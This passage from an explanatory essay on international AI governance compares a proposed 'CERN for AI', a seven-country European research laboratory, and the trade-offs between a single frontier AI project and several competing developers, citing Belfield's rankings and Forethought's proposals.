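Supporters of joint projects often call for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that countries set up together when particle accelerators became too expensive for any one of them. Belfield accepts the comparison on cost but sees a serious difference in purpose. CERN does basic science and has included geopolitical rivals, whereas frontier AI has much greater military uses and is more tempting to steal.

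A European laboratory announced in December 2026 is closer to CERN in purpose and structure. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it as a non-profit for long-term research. Private partners promised 800 million euros over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven countries are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, and other countries can join their consortium. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

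That computing time equals about 11,400 processors running all year. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on a cluster of 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, according to Belfield. The laboratory is therefore unlikely to give its members a decisive advantage in training large models, though it also plans to explore other methods. A country would lose little by leaving, since it would be contributing time on public machines and could presumably withhold any it had not yet provided. The founders want to practise open science, which would benefit outsiders and weaken the reason to join. But they have not yet chosen licences for results and models, and restrictive ones would make membership more valuable.

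### One project or several

People who fear concentration worry most about what a single project could do once nobody could compete with it. Its leaders might use the technology to entrench themselves, or one government might seize it. Even an honest project could repeat the same mistake everywhere, and Belfield warns that a uniform approach to training could have unintended consequences. International control does not remove the danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member country.

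People who fear competition among many developers worry about what happens before anyone wins. Developers under pressure spend less on safety, and each additional project adds a set of weights that somebody could steal. Forethought favors a monopoly mainly because it would give the developer time, and argues that the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. But a project that excluded China might still race against it. Forethought also proposes training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to build a decisive lead. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for more control over how developers proceed.

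Belfield compares a private project, a national one and an allied one on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The one on misuse assumes that allies could restrain the US in practice. If they could not, the allied project would be about as vulnerable to misuse as a national one.

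Forethought's plan is meant to address both fears by having one project that no single country controls. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes leaving development to one or more companies, encouraging people around the world to own shares in them, and reducing the risk that a government expropriates them. Wide ownership spreads profits more reliably than it spreads control, because scattered shareholders may be unable to stop a company's managers or the government that regulates them.

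The choice depends partly on which mistake would be easier to correct. Rival developers could still merge later if no disaster came first. Members could break up a single project only while they could still overrule whoever ran it.
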